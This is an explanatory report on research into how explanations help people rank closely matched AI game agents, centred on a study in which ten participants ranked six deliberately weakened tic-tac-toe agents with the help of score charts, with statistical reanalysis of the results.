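# How explanation detail affects users' comparison of AI agents of similar quality

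## Comparing AI agents with the help of explanations

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that builds tools to show people how AI systems reach their decisions. Most of these tools explain one system at a time, but people also have to choose among systems. AI agents are systems that make sequences of decisions, such as the moves in a game or a car's manoeuvres in traffic. They are hard to compare because no single decision shows how good an agent is.

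*How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes two people who need to compare AI systems. Blair is shopping for a self-driving car, and Dillon, a software developer, wants a ready-made machine-learning model to build into an application. Neither can count on getting their first choice, because Blair's favourite car may be too expensive or arrive late, and the model at the top of Dillon's benchmark may cost too much to run or be too hard to understand. They therefore need a rough ranking of at least the top few candidates before anyone has collected much performance data. The paper compares them to a sports coach who has to pick a team based on drills and practice matches, before the season has produced any statistics.

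Where a good simulator exists, testing every candidate agent thoroughly is probably better than relying on explanations. Researchers who study explanations use a large test themselves to establish the true order of their agents, called the ground truth, and participants do not see the results while they are judging the agents. Dodge and colleagues are concerned with cases where large-scale data from real use are expensive to collect or don't exist yet. In those cases, the question is how far an explanation can substitute for the missing data.

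### How an agent decides

*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car approaching the highway exit it needs. The car's situation at that moment (its lane and speed, the traffic around it, the distance to the exit) is a state. In each state the car has several possible actions, such as leaving the highway or driving on, and its policy is the rule for choosing among them. Engineers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a numerical score, called a reward, for what happens after each action, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward. The car's designers might reward it for reaching the destination and penalize it for delays and collisions.

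Many agents also estimate how much reward will follow if they take a given action in a given state. This estimate is a Q-value, written Q(s, a) for state s and action a. Suppose that at the exit the car's Q-value is 0.9 for leaving and 0.3 for driving on, because missing the exit means a long detour. A car that always takes the action with the highest Q-value will leave. On an empty stretch of road, the Q-values for two lanes might be 0.71 and 0.70, so the choice of lane hardly matters.

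Q-values need care when used to compare two cars. They are the agent's own estimates, so a badly trained car can have a high Q-value for a terrible manoeuvre. The two cars' Q-values may also be on different scales. If one car's Q-value for leaving is 0.9 and the other's is 0.6, Blair can't tell from those numbers which car drives better. Amitai and Amir rescale each agent's Q-values before comparing them, which puts them on a common scale but doesn't correct wrong estimates.

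Explanations can be local or global. A local explanation covers one decision, such as why the car left the highway at a particular point. It might list the Q-values of the available actions, or use a saliency map to mark the parts of the road scene that most influenced the choice. A global explanation covers how the car drives in general. One common form is the strategy summary, a short set of clips chosen to show how an agent behaves. Blair's question is global, but a person can also try to answer it by looking at local explanations of many decisions and forming an overall judgement.

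### What counts as detail

Asking whether close competitors need "more detailed" explanations runs together several things that a designer can change separately.

One way explanations differ in detail is the amount of information they give about each decision. At the exit, the car's screen could show only the chosen action, the Q-value of every action, or the Q-values together with a saliency map. Dodge et al. varied detail in this way in an experiment with a small strategy game called 4-Towers. Some participants saw saliency maps, some saw bars showing the agent's predicted future reward by type, and a group labelled "Everything" saw both.

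Another is the choice of moments. Nobody can watch a car drive for a year, so whoever makes a strategy summary has to choose how many clips to include and which ones. A summary with more clips can be less informative. Blair would learn less from ten clips of a car cruising along an empty road than from one clip of a crowded exit.

Finally, explanations differ in whether they compare the agents directly. Amitai and Amir point out a weakness of summaries made separately for each agent. Two good cars will probably each have a large difference between its Q-values at the exit, so a method that looks for important moments will pick the exit for both, and both cars will take it. Blair then watches two nearly identical clips, even if the cars drive quite differently everywhere else. If the two summaries show different situations instead, Blair can't see what the second car would have done in the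 first car's place. A contrastive explanation, which shows how one choice or agent differs from another, avoids both problems by putting the two cars in the same state and showing where they act differently. Amitai and Amir built such a method and tested it on agents that play the arcade game Frogger, among others.

These kinds of detail can't replace each other. When both cars do the same sensible thing in a clip, adding Q-values gives Blair more to read without helping to tell the cars apart.

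### Resolution, and why it is not the same as detail

Dodge and colleagues borrow the term "resolution" from microscopy to describe what Blair needs. The University of Geneva's *Optical Resolution* defines a microscope's resolution as the smallest separation at which an observer or a camera can still tell two points on a specimen apart. According to a tutorial from James Madison University, the limit for the best lenses there is about 0.2 micrometres, and two objects closer together than that look like one. By analogy, explanation resolution is the smallest difference between agents that people can detect with the help of an explanation. As with microscopes, "high" resolution means that the detectable difference is small.

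We can measure an explanation's detail by counting its charts, clips and numbers, but measuring its resolution requires an experiment with participants, because resolution also depends on the readers. Microscopists make a similar distinction between magnification and resolution. According to the James Madison tutorial, resolution does not depend on magnification, and past a certain point a bigger image shows nothing new about the sample. *Guidelines for Understanding Magnification in the Modern Digital Microscope Era* calls this "empty magnification". Similarly, an explanation could include more charts and more Q-values per chart without helping anyone tell the agents apart.

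More detail could in principle make it harder for users to tell similar agents apart, because extra charts take time to read and can be misread. The analogy with empty magnification may understate this risk, since empty magnification merely adds nothing.

*Explanations and Processes to Enable Humans to Assess AI* (Dodge, 2022) reports a follow-up experiment in which 87 people ranked four closely matched game-playing agents. Depending on their group, they saw no explanation, one of three types of chart, two of them, or all three. Rankings were scored by ranking loss, which is the sum of the distances between each agent's assigned place and its true place. A perfect ranking scores 0, a backwards one scores 8, and random guessing averages 5. People who saw no explanation had a mean loss of 3.82. The loss was higher for people who saw all three charts, at 4.55, and only slightly lower for those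 who saw the best pair of charts, at 3.60.

The group given all the explanations scored closer to guessing than the group given none. This doesn't show that the extra charts did harm, because each of the eight groups had only about eleven people, and a difference of 0.7 between groups that small could easily be luck. But the result would be unexpected if more detail reliably helped people tell the agents apart.

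Dodge and colleagues propose average ranking loss as a direct measure of explanation resolution, with a lower loss meaning a higher resolution. This measure doesn't quite match their definition, because a microscope's resolution is reported as a distance, while ranking loss is the amount of error on one particular set of agents. It would fall if the experimenter used agents that differed more in quality, even if the explanation stayed the same. Ranking loss can therefore show which of two explanations works better on the same agents, but not how small a difference either one lets people see. Measuring that requires an experiment that varies the difference between agents.

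### The hypothesis: three ranges of quality gap

The quality gap is the true difference in performance between two agents on a stated measure, such as games won or exits missed. Dodge and colleagues illustrate how they think it matters with a made-up chart of skill ratings for the players of a game, on which they place a few imaginary agents. The gap between a beginner and an expert is so large that watching them once may be enough to tell which is better. People may need an explanation to tell two experts apart. When two agents are closer still, people may be unable to rank them even with an explanation.

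In Blair's terms, a car that misses half its exits is easy to tell from a car that misses none. If two cars both make their exits but one tends to cut across the lanes at the last second, the outcomes of a handful of test drives could be identical. A display of Q-values might still reveal that tendency, if that car's estimates for a late lane change are nearly as high as for an early one. It is hard to imagine an explanation that would help users distinguish two cars that differ by one missed exit in a hundred thousand.

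Dodge and colleagues hedge every part of the hypothesis with "may", though it sounds close to common sense. Their chart contains no data and doesn't show where one range ends and the next begins. It couldn't give a fixed boundary, because the number of games a viewer needs to watch to tell which agent is better depends on the gap between them. For example, two agents might play each other, with no draws, while a viewer looks only at who wins. If the better agent wins 95% of games, the viewer can watch one game, pick the winner and be right 95% of the time. If the better agent wins 60% of games, the viewer has to count the results of about 65 games to be that reliable. At 52%, it takes about 1,700. The number of games needed grows with the inverse square of the better agent's edge over 50%, so halving the edge roughly quadruples the number.

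Whether people can see a gap in quality between agents by watching them depends on how long they can watch. After a month, they may easily see a difference that they missed in an afternoon. The ranges describe a particular combination of agents, viewers and viewing time more than they describe the agents themselves.

The same arithmetic suggests why an explanation might help in the middle range. The result of a game gives very little information and is affected by luck. But a game contains many decisions, and an explanation can reveal something about each of them, including mistakes that the opponent failed to punish. This only works if the explanation shows the weaker agent's faults and the viewer can recognise them. Most people know that swerving across three lanes is bad driving, but far fewer could tell whether a strong Go program has misjudged a position. For those who can't, a chart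 of the program's estimates may be no more useful than the final score.

### What would test it

The hypothesis contains two claims. The first, that agents are harder to tell apart when they are similar in quality, is almost certainly true, since it holds even for the viewer above who only counts wins. The second, that detail matters more when agents are similar, is much more interesting. A study can confirm the first by finding that people make more mistakes about similar agents, but this doesn't show that the second is true, because people might make just as many mistakes with a more detailed explanation.

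To test the claim about detail, an experimenter would measure how often people pick the better agent at several quality gaps and, at each gap, with several levels of detail, including no explanation. The experimenter should assign explanations at random, so that keener participants don't all get the more detailed ones, and should also control viewing time, since time spent on charts leaves less for watching games. If the hypothesis is right, nearly everyone will succeed at the widest gap whatever they see, success at middling gaps will rise with detail, and people will do no better than guessing at the narrowest gap. It would count against the hypothesis if detail helped equally at every gap where there is room to improve, or if it made no difference at the middling gaps.

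In one of the two experiments closest to this design, Dodge and colleagues had ten people rank six agents of differing quality, but the participants chose which explanations to look at. The follow-up with 87 people assigned the explanations and fixed the time per game, but it used only one set of four agents, all similar in quality. It therefore did not test how the same charts would perform on agents that differed more in quality.

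## Ranking six game-playing agents: the 2022 study

Dodge and colleagues gave ten people up to two hours to rank six game-playing agents from best to worst, with three kinds of chart to help them. They call the study qualitative, meaning they wanted to see how people approach such a task more than to test which chart works best. It is still worth examining closely because they published the full results of the tournament that determined the agents' true order, and enough about each participant's errors to reconstruct all ten rankings.

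### The game and the agent

The agents play an enlarged version of tic-tac-toe. Two players, X and O, take turns placing pieces on a board nine squares wide and four high, and the first to line up four wins. Many researchers who study this kind of agent use StarCraft, a fast and complicated war game, but a single game lasts between 15 minutes and an hour, and someone comparing six agents needs to see many games. Tic-tac-toe is also familiar to nearly everyone.

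An agent turns a board into a move in four steps:

1. It encodes the position as two grids, one marking its own pieces and the other marking its opponent's.
2. A neural network takes the grids and estimates, for each of the 36 squares, the chances of a win, a loss and a draw if the agent plays there.
3. The agent subtracts the chance of a loss from the chance of a win, which gives each square a score between −1 and 1.
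4. It rules out the occupied squares and picks one of the others at random, with the odds weighted so heavily towards high scores that it nearly always plays the best-scoring square or one close to it.

Without the randomness in the last step, the same two agents would play an identical game every time they met, so a participant would learn nothing from a rematch. The score is a kind of Q-value, the agent's expected reward when a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0.

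An appendix to Dodge's dissertation gives the network's estimates for one move. X could complete a row of four by filling a gap, while O was threatening to win in at least three places. For the winning square, the network estimated a 61.8% chance of a win and a 37.7% chance of a loss, so the score was 0.618 − 0.377 = 0.241. No other free square scored above −0.129, so the agent took the winning square. This was the right choice, but the estimate was poor, because a move that completes four in a row wins 100% of the time.

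This sloppiness is partly due to the training method. The original agent learned by playing 125,000 games against an opponent that moved at random. For each available move, the researchers simulated ten games in which both sides played randomly from there on, and trained the network to predict the shares of wins, losses and draws. Dodge points out that this leads to poor defence. A random opponent with three in a row will usually miss the winning square, so the simulated games make the threat look less dangerous than it is. Training also penalised an error about a hopeless square as heavily as an error about a winning one. After training, the agent still beat a random opponent in 98.2% of games, and its estimates were good enough to produce charts that made sense.

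### Making worse agents on purpose

Dodge and colleagues created agents of different quality by damaging copies of this agent. They call the copies mutant agents, after mutation testing, a software engineering technique from the 1970s. Engineers plant small errors in a program, such as a minus sign instead of a plus, and check whether their tests detect them.

To make each mutant, the researchers copied the trained network and added a random number to every weight in one of six layers (the successive stages of calculation between the board and the estimates). The random numbers came from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation that set the strength of the noise. Using four standard deviations (0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10) on each of the six layers produced 24 mutants, and the researchers picked five of these to join the undamaged original.

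They then ran a tournament in which every pair of agents played 1,000 games, so each agent played 5,000. The number of games an agent won determined its true rank. Each agent also played 1,000 games against a random player.

| Agent | Strength of noise | Layer with noise | Tournament wins (of 5,000) | Wins against a random player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 (original) | none | none | 4,470 | 98.2% |
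| Agent 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 3,811 | 94.2% |
| Agent 3 | 0.1 | 3 | 2,712 | 92.9% |
| Agent 4 | 1 | 5 | 2,017 | 73.0% |
| Agent 5 | 1 | 4 | 1,474 | 81.4% |
| Agent 6 | 1 | 1 | 503 | 48.0% |

Agents 4, 5 and 6 have noise of the same strength, but Agent 6 plays no better than a random player, while the other two play clearly better than random. The harm depends on where the noise lands, so an experimenter who wants a particular quality gap has to make a batch of mutants, test them, and choose among them.

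The true order also depends on the test. Agent 4 won more tournament games than Agent 5, but Agent 5 did better against a random player. The study ranks the agents by tournament results, which seems reasonable for agents that will play each other, but someone who ranked Agent 5 above Agent 4 would not be obviously wrong.

The gaps between one agent and the next range from 543 wins to 1,099, although Dodge and colleagues describe the six agents as evenly spread, about 700 wins apart. The head-to-head results are even more uneven. Each row below shows how many of 1,000 games that agent won against the agent at the top of the column. Thirteen games ended in draws, all involving Agent 6.

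| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Agent 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | – | 726 | 837 | 967 | 965 | 975 |
| Agent 2 | 274 | – | 668 | 940 | 965 | 964 |
| Agent 3 | 163 | 332 | – | 526 | 913 | 778 |
| Agent 4 | 33 | 60 | 474 | – | 592 | 858 |
| Agent 5 | 35 | 35 | 87 | 408 | – | 909 |
| Agent 6 | 25 | 36 | 222 | 141 | 79 | – |

Agent 5 beats Agent 6 nine times out of ten, while Agents 3 and 4 are almost even against each other. Agent 3 ranks higher than Agent 4 because it won 332 games against Agent 2, while Agent 4 won only 60, and because it beat Agent 5 far more reliably. Agent 4 has the better record against Agent 6, though. A participant would have learned very little from the result of a game between Agents 3 and 4, and more from watching how each played against Agent 2.

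A great advantage of mutants is that they take almost no resources to make. The method needs no further training and works on nearly any neural network. It also lets an experimenter make agents as similar or as different as the experiment requires, which is useful for studying explanation resolution, although the researchers here used only one set of six.

The researchers acknowledge that random noise may not resemble the systematic errors that real AI systems make. Dodge also produced weak agents by taking snapshots at different points in training, by training agents against a single type of opponent until they were good at little else, and by "poisoning" agents, for example so that they treated certain squares as permanently occupied by the opponent. A person could describe a poisoned agent's fault in one sentence, but a mutant's damage is spread over a whole layer and may not produce any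 habit that a viewer could name. This could make mutants harder to tell apart than two commercial products with the same difference in win rate.

All six agents descend from the same network, so they probably also share the poor defence that came from its training. A participant who noticed an agent ignoring an obvious threat had found a real fault, but the other five may have had the same one.

### Three charts of the same scores

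Participants saw the game board with a chart underneath and a control panel to the left. They stepped through each game one move at a time, and the chart grew as they went. It covered only the agent playing X. To see how the agent playing O scored its options, they had to start a game in which that agent played X.

Scores Through-Time shows how the agent scored every square of the board at every decision. Successive decisions run along the bottom and scores up the side. Each decision adds a column of 36 small rectangles, one per square, placed at the height of that square's score. The rectangle for the square the agent chose is in the agent's colour. A viewer can see whether the chosen move was near the top of its column, and whether the columns drift upwards or downwards as the game goes on. Pointing at a rectangle highlights the matching square on the board.

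The charts include squares that already hold a piece. A well-trained agent gives these squares very low scores, so a high score for one is a visible sign of damage. In the move from Dodge's appendix, X already had a piece on the square with the second-highest score. The agent couldn't have played there, because it rules out occupied squares before it moves, but a viewer could have spotted the mistake.

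Scores On-the-Board splits the same information into 36 charts arranged like the board. Each chart tracks its square's score over the game, showing how good a move there looked at different times. If O gets three in a row, the score for the square that would block the fourth should jump. One participant used Scores On-the-Board to notice that Agent 3 kept misjudging obvious defensive moves, the weakness one would expect from its training.

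Scores Best-to-Worst sorts the 36 scores from each decision and draws them as a line of rectangles descending from left to right. The latest line is in the agent's colour, and earlier ones fade through shades of grey. Dodge and colleagues assign it the same question as Scores Through-Time, but the sorting makes it easier to see how the agent's options compared. A steep drop at the left means one move scored well above the rest, while a flat start means the agent scored several moves about equally. However, a viewer looking for an earlier decision has to search for it among the grey lines.

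All three charts show the same 36 scores per decision, so participants who switched between charts saw the scores arranged differently but got no additional information about the agent. They also could not view two agents side by side, because the screen had room for only one chart of one agent. In this study, "more detail" could therefore only mean more time with the charts, more games, or more ways of looking at the same scores.

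### Two hours of watching and ranking

The researchers recruited participants with flyers around the community. The six women and four men were aged 20 to 68. Two had a background in art, two in computer science, four in various kinds of engineering, one in English and one in finance. Each came to the lab alone, received 20 dollars, and began with a tutorial on the game, the agents and the charts.

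The researchers randomly named the agents after colours, such as Orange, Pink and Sky, so that participants could not infer anything about an agent from its name. Participants decided which two agents should play, who moved first, which chart to look at and how long to spend on each move. They thought aloud as they went. After each game they filled in a short review form and rated both agents from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert). A researcher then asked whether they wanted to make a provisional ranking or see more games. They could submit a final ranking whenever they were ready.

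This freedom suits a study of how people behave, but it makes the results harder to compare because no two participants saw the same games. The researchers also made small changes to the software between sessions, including fixing bugs, changing colours and adding a slider for rewinding a game, so some participants had slightly better tools than others.

The review form is based on the After-Action Review, a procedure the US Army devised for learning from what has just happened. Dodge and several co-authors had already adapted it for people who assess AI systems. Their version has seven steps: learn the rules, learn the agent's objectives, consider what was supposed to happen, identify what did happen, examine why, write down what can be learned from it, and draw lessons from the whole session. In earlier studies, participants went through the middle steps after every three decisions. In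 the ranking study they did so once per game, and the researchers left out the question of what was supposed to happen because the agent was always supposed to win. Participants wrote on the form what happened, what was good, bad or interesting, whether the chart helped explain the agent's behaviour, and what they would change about its decisions.

There is good evidence that this kind of review helps people find faults. Dodge summarises a controlled study, led by Roli Khanna, in which 65 people looked for ten known bugs in an agent that played a strategy game. All had at least ten hours' experience with such games, and none had taken a class in AI. A coin flip decided who would use the review process, and both groups saw the same explanations. Participants who used the review found 23.3% of the bugs on average, compared with 8.0% for those who didn't. The review group filed about twice as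 many reports (13.2 against 6.3), which would have turned up a few extra bugs by luck alone, but a larger share of their reports also described a real bug (17.9% against 11.6%).

The structured questions nearly tripled the number of bugs people found, with no change to the explanations. But more than four in five reports from the group that found more bugs were wrong, and the evidence for a difference in accuracy (p = 0.046) is much weaker than for the difference in bugs found (p < 0.0001). The task also differed from the ranking study's, since people looked for faults in a single agent instead of comparing several. Everyone in the ranking study filled in the forms, so its results can't show whether the review improved the rankings. Someone without such forms, like Blair shopping for a car, might do worse.

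### How to score a ranking

Dodge and colleagues scored each ranking in two ways. The ranking loss, taken from the follow-up experiment with four agents, adds up how many places each agent is from its true position. The second measure, which they call the pigeonhole score, is the number of agents in the right place.

The participant known as P10 provides a useful example. From best to worst, P10's ranking was Agent 2, Agent 3, Agent 4, Agent 1, Agent 6, Agent 5. Agent 1 belongs at the top and came fourth, which adds 3 to the loss. Agents 2, 3 and 4 are each one place too high, which adds another 3. Agents 5 and 6 have swapped places, adding 2. The ranking loss is therefore 8, and the pigeonhole score is 0. (Dodge and colleagues write that P10 put the best agent third, but their own table of errors has it fourth.)

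P10's score of zero out of six somewhat understates the quality of their ranking. P10 put Agents 2, 3 and 4 in the correct order and placed the two worst agents at the bottom. Most of the error came from misjudging Agent 1, which P10 had seen play only once, in a game that Agent 1 lost to Agent 3. Moving one agent down three places pushes three others up by one, so a single misjudgement can make four placements wrong. Ranking loss penalises such a ranking less harshly because it distinguishes small errors from large ones.

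Random ranking gives a baseline for both scores. If someone ranks the six agents at random, the agent that belongs first is equally likely to be off by 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 places, so it lands 2.5 places from its true position on average. The average is 11/6 for the agent that belongs second and 3/2 for the third, and the bottom three agents have the same averages in reverse order. The expected loss is the sum of all six averages, 35/3, or about 11.7. The worst possible loss is 18, for a ranking that is exactly backwards. A random ranking places one agent correctly on average.

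### What the participants got right and wrong

The table shows where each participant placed each agent. A perfect ranking reads 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 across the row.

| Participant | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Agent 6 | Ranking loss | Exact places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P01 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| P02 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| P03 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
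| P04 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| P05 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| P06 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| P07 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| P08 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| P09 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| P10 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Exact places, of ten | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 | | |

This report gives P05's loss as 6, whereas Dodge and colleagues print 4. The printed figure seems to be a mistake, because the individual errors they show for P05 add up to 6, and two averages elsewhere in the paper are correct only if the loss was 6. The correction raises the total loss across all ten participants from 38 to 40 and the mean from 3.8 to 4.0, but changes nothing important.

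On both scores, the participants did far better than chance. Their mean loss was about a third of the average for random rankings, and they placed an average of 2.9 agents in the correct position, compared with 1 by chance. P04 and P09 each got the whole order right, a 1 in 720 chance by guessing. Seven of the ten participants had a loss of 4 or less, which only 24 of the 720 possible orders (1 in 30) would give, and even P10 did better than the random average.

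Most of the mistakes were small. Participants misplaced agents 31 times, 23 of them by one place and seven by two. The only three-place error was P10's ranking of Agent 1. P06 and P07 each swapped Agent 1 with Agent 2 and Agent 3 with Agent 4, and ranked the other two agents correctly.

Seven people gave the best agent its correct rank and seven did so for the worst, but only three ranked Agent 3 correctly and only three ranked Agent 4 correctly. P09, one of the two who got everything right, was confident about the top and bottom but said "these middle guys are a little fussier". Dodge and colleagues conclude that people may need high-resolution explanations for agents like those in the middle, although nobody in the study ranked the agents without explanations.

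The order in which people put each pair of agents shows which ones they confused, which exact placement doesn't. Seven of the ten correctly put Agent 3 above Agent 4, even if they misplaced one or both in the full ranking. Only five ordered Agents 4 and 5 correctly, which is what coin flips would produce. The order of this pair also depends on whether one goes by the tournament or by games against a random player.

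### Which charts people used

The researchers expected everyone to try all three charts and prompted participants who had ignored one. Participants' habits still differed widely, and no chart was the main choice of a majority. Five people had Scores Through-Time on screen for more than half of their time, and three did the same with Scores Best-to-Worst. Nobody spent most of their time on Scores On-the-Board, though several used it as a second opinion.

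The two people with perfect rankings used the charts very differently, so their accuracy probably didn't come from a particular chart. P04 kept Scores Through-Time on screen for 98% of the session, and said it felt familiar because it resembled the charts sports broadcasters use to show a team's chances of winning. P09 divided the time almost evenly, with 28% on Scores Through-Time, 37% on Scores On-the-Board and 35% on Scores Best-to-Worst.

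Some of the differences were a matter of taste. P03 decided during the tutorial that Scores On-the-Board was too busy and refused to use it, while P09 thought it looked cleaner than the others because nothing in it overlapped. P09 found Scores Best-to-Worst confusing, but P02 found it helpful for comparing possible moves. Half of the participants stayed with one chart for at least ten minutes before moving to another, and two others switched back and forth between charts to compare them.

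To show how one might measure explanation resolution, Dodge and colleagues grouped the participants by the charts they had mainly used and averaged the losses in each group. The four who relied on Scores Through-Time had the lowest average, at 3.5. The highest was 6, for the combination of Scores On-the-Board and Scores Best-to-Worst, but that group was P01 alone, and two of the other three groups also had only one member. The researchers say that the calculation is only an illustration, and it would be a mistake to choose a chart based on it.

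Two participants found ways around the limits of the software. One of them, P06, wanted to compare agents at the same stage of a game, which the screen didn't allow. P06 opened a game for each agent with the same opponent and the same order of play, advanced every game by two moves, looked at each agent's chart in turn, and then repeated these steps. This took 357 switches between agents, while no other participant made more than 17. Watching the lines for several agents change over a few moves corrected P06's initial belief that a steep line in Scores Best-to-Worst was the mark of a good agent. P06's final ranking was still no better than average, with a loss of 4.

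After working out a likely order, P09 drew a diagram for each agent to keep track of its possible opponents and the results so far. P09 then watched a few more games to fill in the missing pairings and submitted a perfect ranking. P08 tried something similar but wrote down only the winners. Late in the session, P08 noticed that Agent 6 had never won and put this down to not having watched it. Agent 6 had in fact played in three of the seven games P08 had seen, which a simple list of losers would have shown.

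### The ratings after each game

Participants also gave scores from 1 to 5 after every game, which can be used to rank the agents. Dodge and colleagues averaged each participant's ratings of each agent and found that these averages followed the true order more closely than the final rankings did. In the final rankings, participants were least accurate at placing the middle agents in their exact positions, while the ratings fell more or less steadily from Agent 1 to Agent 6. Dodge and colleagues suggest that researchers might do better to collect judgements after each game than to ask for a ranking only at the end.

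That may be right, because a rating given straight after a game doesn't depend on remembering what happened an hour earlier. But the comparison is between the general trend of many ratings and a count of how often individuals were exactly correct, and a trend across ten people hides errors that cancel out. The final rankings look much better when treated the same way. Participants gave Agents 1 to 6 average places of 1.5, 2.0, 3.2, 4.3, 4.3 and 5.7, which matches the true order except that Agents 4 and 5 are tied.

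## What the ranking study shows about closely matched agents

Dodge and colleagues infer from the number of exact placements that people might manage with a coarse explanation when comparing the best agent with the worst, but may need a finer one for agents like Agent 3 and Agent 4. They are less cautious in the abstract, where they write that participants "showed the importance of high explanation resolution" for closely matched agents.

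Exact placements are weak evidence, but the study's tables contain better evidence for part of the claim. Most of the figures below on games, pairs and alternative orders are calculated from those tables rather than reported by the researchers.

### What a viewer could learn from results alone

Take again a viewer who only counts wins, but who now suspects that one agent is better and wants to test this. A common standard in statistics has two parts. If the agents were really equal, the viewer should have at most a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the suspected agent is better. If it really is better, by as much as the tournament suggests, the viewer should have an 80% chance of finding this out. When the better agent wins a share p of the games, the number required is roughly

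n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5)]²

where 1.645 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For Agents 3 and 4, p is 0.526. The top of the fraction comes to about 1.243 and the bottom is 0.026, so n is about 2,300.

The formula is unreliable when n is very small, so exact counting is better for lopsided pairs. If two agents are equal, a particular one wins four games in a row one time in 16, which is too often for the 5% standard. It wins five in a row one time in 32, which meets the standard. The viewer therefore needs at least five games, and five are enough for Agents 1 and 6.

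| Pair | Head-to-head wins (of 1,000) | Games needed | Gap in total tournament wins | People who ordered the pair correctly (of ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 6 | 975 to 25 | 5 | 3,967 | 10 |
| Agents 1 and 2 | 726 to 274 | 28 | 659 | 7 |
| Agents 2 and 3 | 668 to 332 | 53 | 1,099 | 8 |
| Agents 3 and 4 | 526 to 474 | 2,300 | 695 | 7 |
| Agents 4 and 5 | 592 to 408 | 181 | 543 | 5 |
| Agents 5 and 6 | 909 to 79 | 8 | 971 | 9 |

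No participant saw more than 34 games, and those had to cover all fifteen possible pairs of agents. Even a viewer who just picks whichever agent has won more would need about 1,000 games between Agents 3 and 4 to be right 95% of the time. The researchers' own 1,000 games between these two are barely enough to show that one is better, since a given one of two equal agents would win 526 or more about one time in twenty.

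The ranking study gives some support to the inference that explanations help people compare closely matched agents. A viewer hardly needs an explanation to see that Agent 1 is better than Agent 6. But watching Agents 3 and 4 play each other doesn't show which is better, so anyone who ranked them correctly for a good reason must have found that reason elsewhere. P09, one of the two participants with a perfect ranking, credited the charts and said of Agent 3's decisions that "it made a lot of sense to me".

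Besides using the charts, a viewer can compare how two agents do against a shared opponent. Agent 3 beat Agent 5 in 913 games out of 1,000 and Agent 4 did so in 592, so about 22 games each against Agent 5 would be enough to separate them by the same standard. That is still more games than anyone watched, but far fewer than 2,300. Results against Agent 6, however, would lead the viewer to rank the two agents in the wrong order.

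Some of the seven people who ordered this pair correctly may also have been lucky. If ten people guessed by flipping coins, seven or more would be right about 17% of the time. P06 wrote that the Scores On-the-Board chart had slightly lowered their confidence in Agent 4, but they still ranked it above Agent 3.

### Why the middle is hard in any case

A simpler explanation for the errors in the middle of the ranking is that the middle agents each have two neighbours to swap places with, while Agents 1 and 6 have only one. Even if all the gaps between agents were equal, the middle agents would end up in the wrong place more often.

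A simple model shows roughly how large this effect is. It starts with the agents in their true order and twice swaps a randomly chosen pair of neighbours. Although every pair is equally hard to rank in this model, the agents at the ends finish in their true places 68% of the time and the four in between only 44%. In the study, the figures were 70% and 38%. The middle agents did slightly worse than in the model, but the difference is two or three placements out of 40. The U-shaped pattern that Dodge and colleagues emphasise is therefore about what one would expect if closeness in quality had no effect.

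Comparing pairs is a fairer test, because each pair is either in the right order or not. Participants ordered neighbouring agents correctly 72% of the time (36 of 50 judgements). They were correct 88% of the time for agents two places apart and 93% for agents three places apart, and they made no mistakes about agents four or five places apart. So people confused close agents more often than distant ones, as hypothesized.

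Agents 3 and 4 may not be the right example. They were nearly even head to head, but the study defines quality by total tournament wins, and two other pairs were closer on that measure. Participants' mistakes matched the gaps in total wins quite well. They had the most trouble with Agents 4 and 5, which have the smallest gap, and the least with the two neighbouring pairs that have the largest gaps. Head-to-head results predict the mistakes badly, since participants did no better on Agents 1 and 2 than on Agents 3 and 4, although Agents 1 and 2 are much easier to tell apart when they play each other. With ten participants, each count of mistakes could easily have been one or two higher or lower.

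Agents 1 and 2 also matter because someone like Blair, the car buyer, mostly cares about the top of the list. Three of the ten participants chose the wrong agent as the best. A coarse explanation might be enough to avoid buying the worst car but not to pick the best one.

The study gives fair evidence that close agents are harder to rank. It does not show that finer explanations would have reduced the errors, since no group had a coarser explanation or none at all. People may instead have needed more games or more time.

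### The true order depends on the test

The true order of closely matched agents can change with the test. Against a random player, Agent 5 won 81.4% of its games and Agent 4 won 73.0%, a difference much too large to be luck over 1,000 games each.

Ranking the agents by that test would swap Agents 4 and 5 and leave the other four in place. Rescoring the ten rankings against this order raises the mean ranking loss only slightly, from 4.0 to 4.2, but it changes which participants did well. P04 and P09, who had perfect rankings, now have a loss of 2, and no participant has a perfect ranking. P03 and P08 also have a loss of 2, down from 4.

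The tournament order also depends on which agents take part. If only Agents 3, 4 and 6 had competed, Agent 4 would have finished ahead of Agent 3, with 1,332 wins to 1,304, because it beats Agent 6, the weakest agent, more often. Agents 3, 4 and 5 had 778, 858 and 909 wins against Agent 6, the reverse of their tournament order.

No sensible test would rank Agent 6 above Agent 1, but as the gap between two agents shrinks, reasonable tests become more likely to disagree about which is better. A participant can then understand both agents perfectly well and still lose points. This is a problem for any attempt to measure explanation resolution with very similar agents.

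### Watching many games or studying a few

Dodge and colleagues also sorted participants by how they spent their two hours. Four people watched many games quickly, with a median of 13 games at a little over three minutes each. Five watched fewer games and studied each for longer. One person fitted neither group because they watched few games and didn't spend long on them.

The four participants who watched many games ranked the agents more accurately than the five who studied games closely. On average, they put 4.25 agents in exactly the right place, compared with 2 for the other group, and their mean loss was 2, compared with 5.6. Both perfect rankings came from participants who watched many games.

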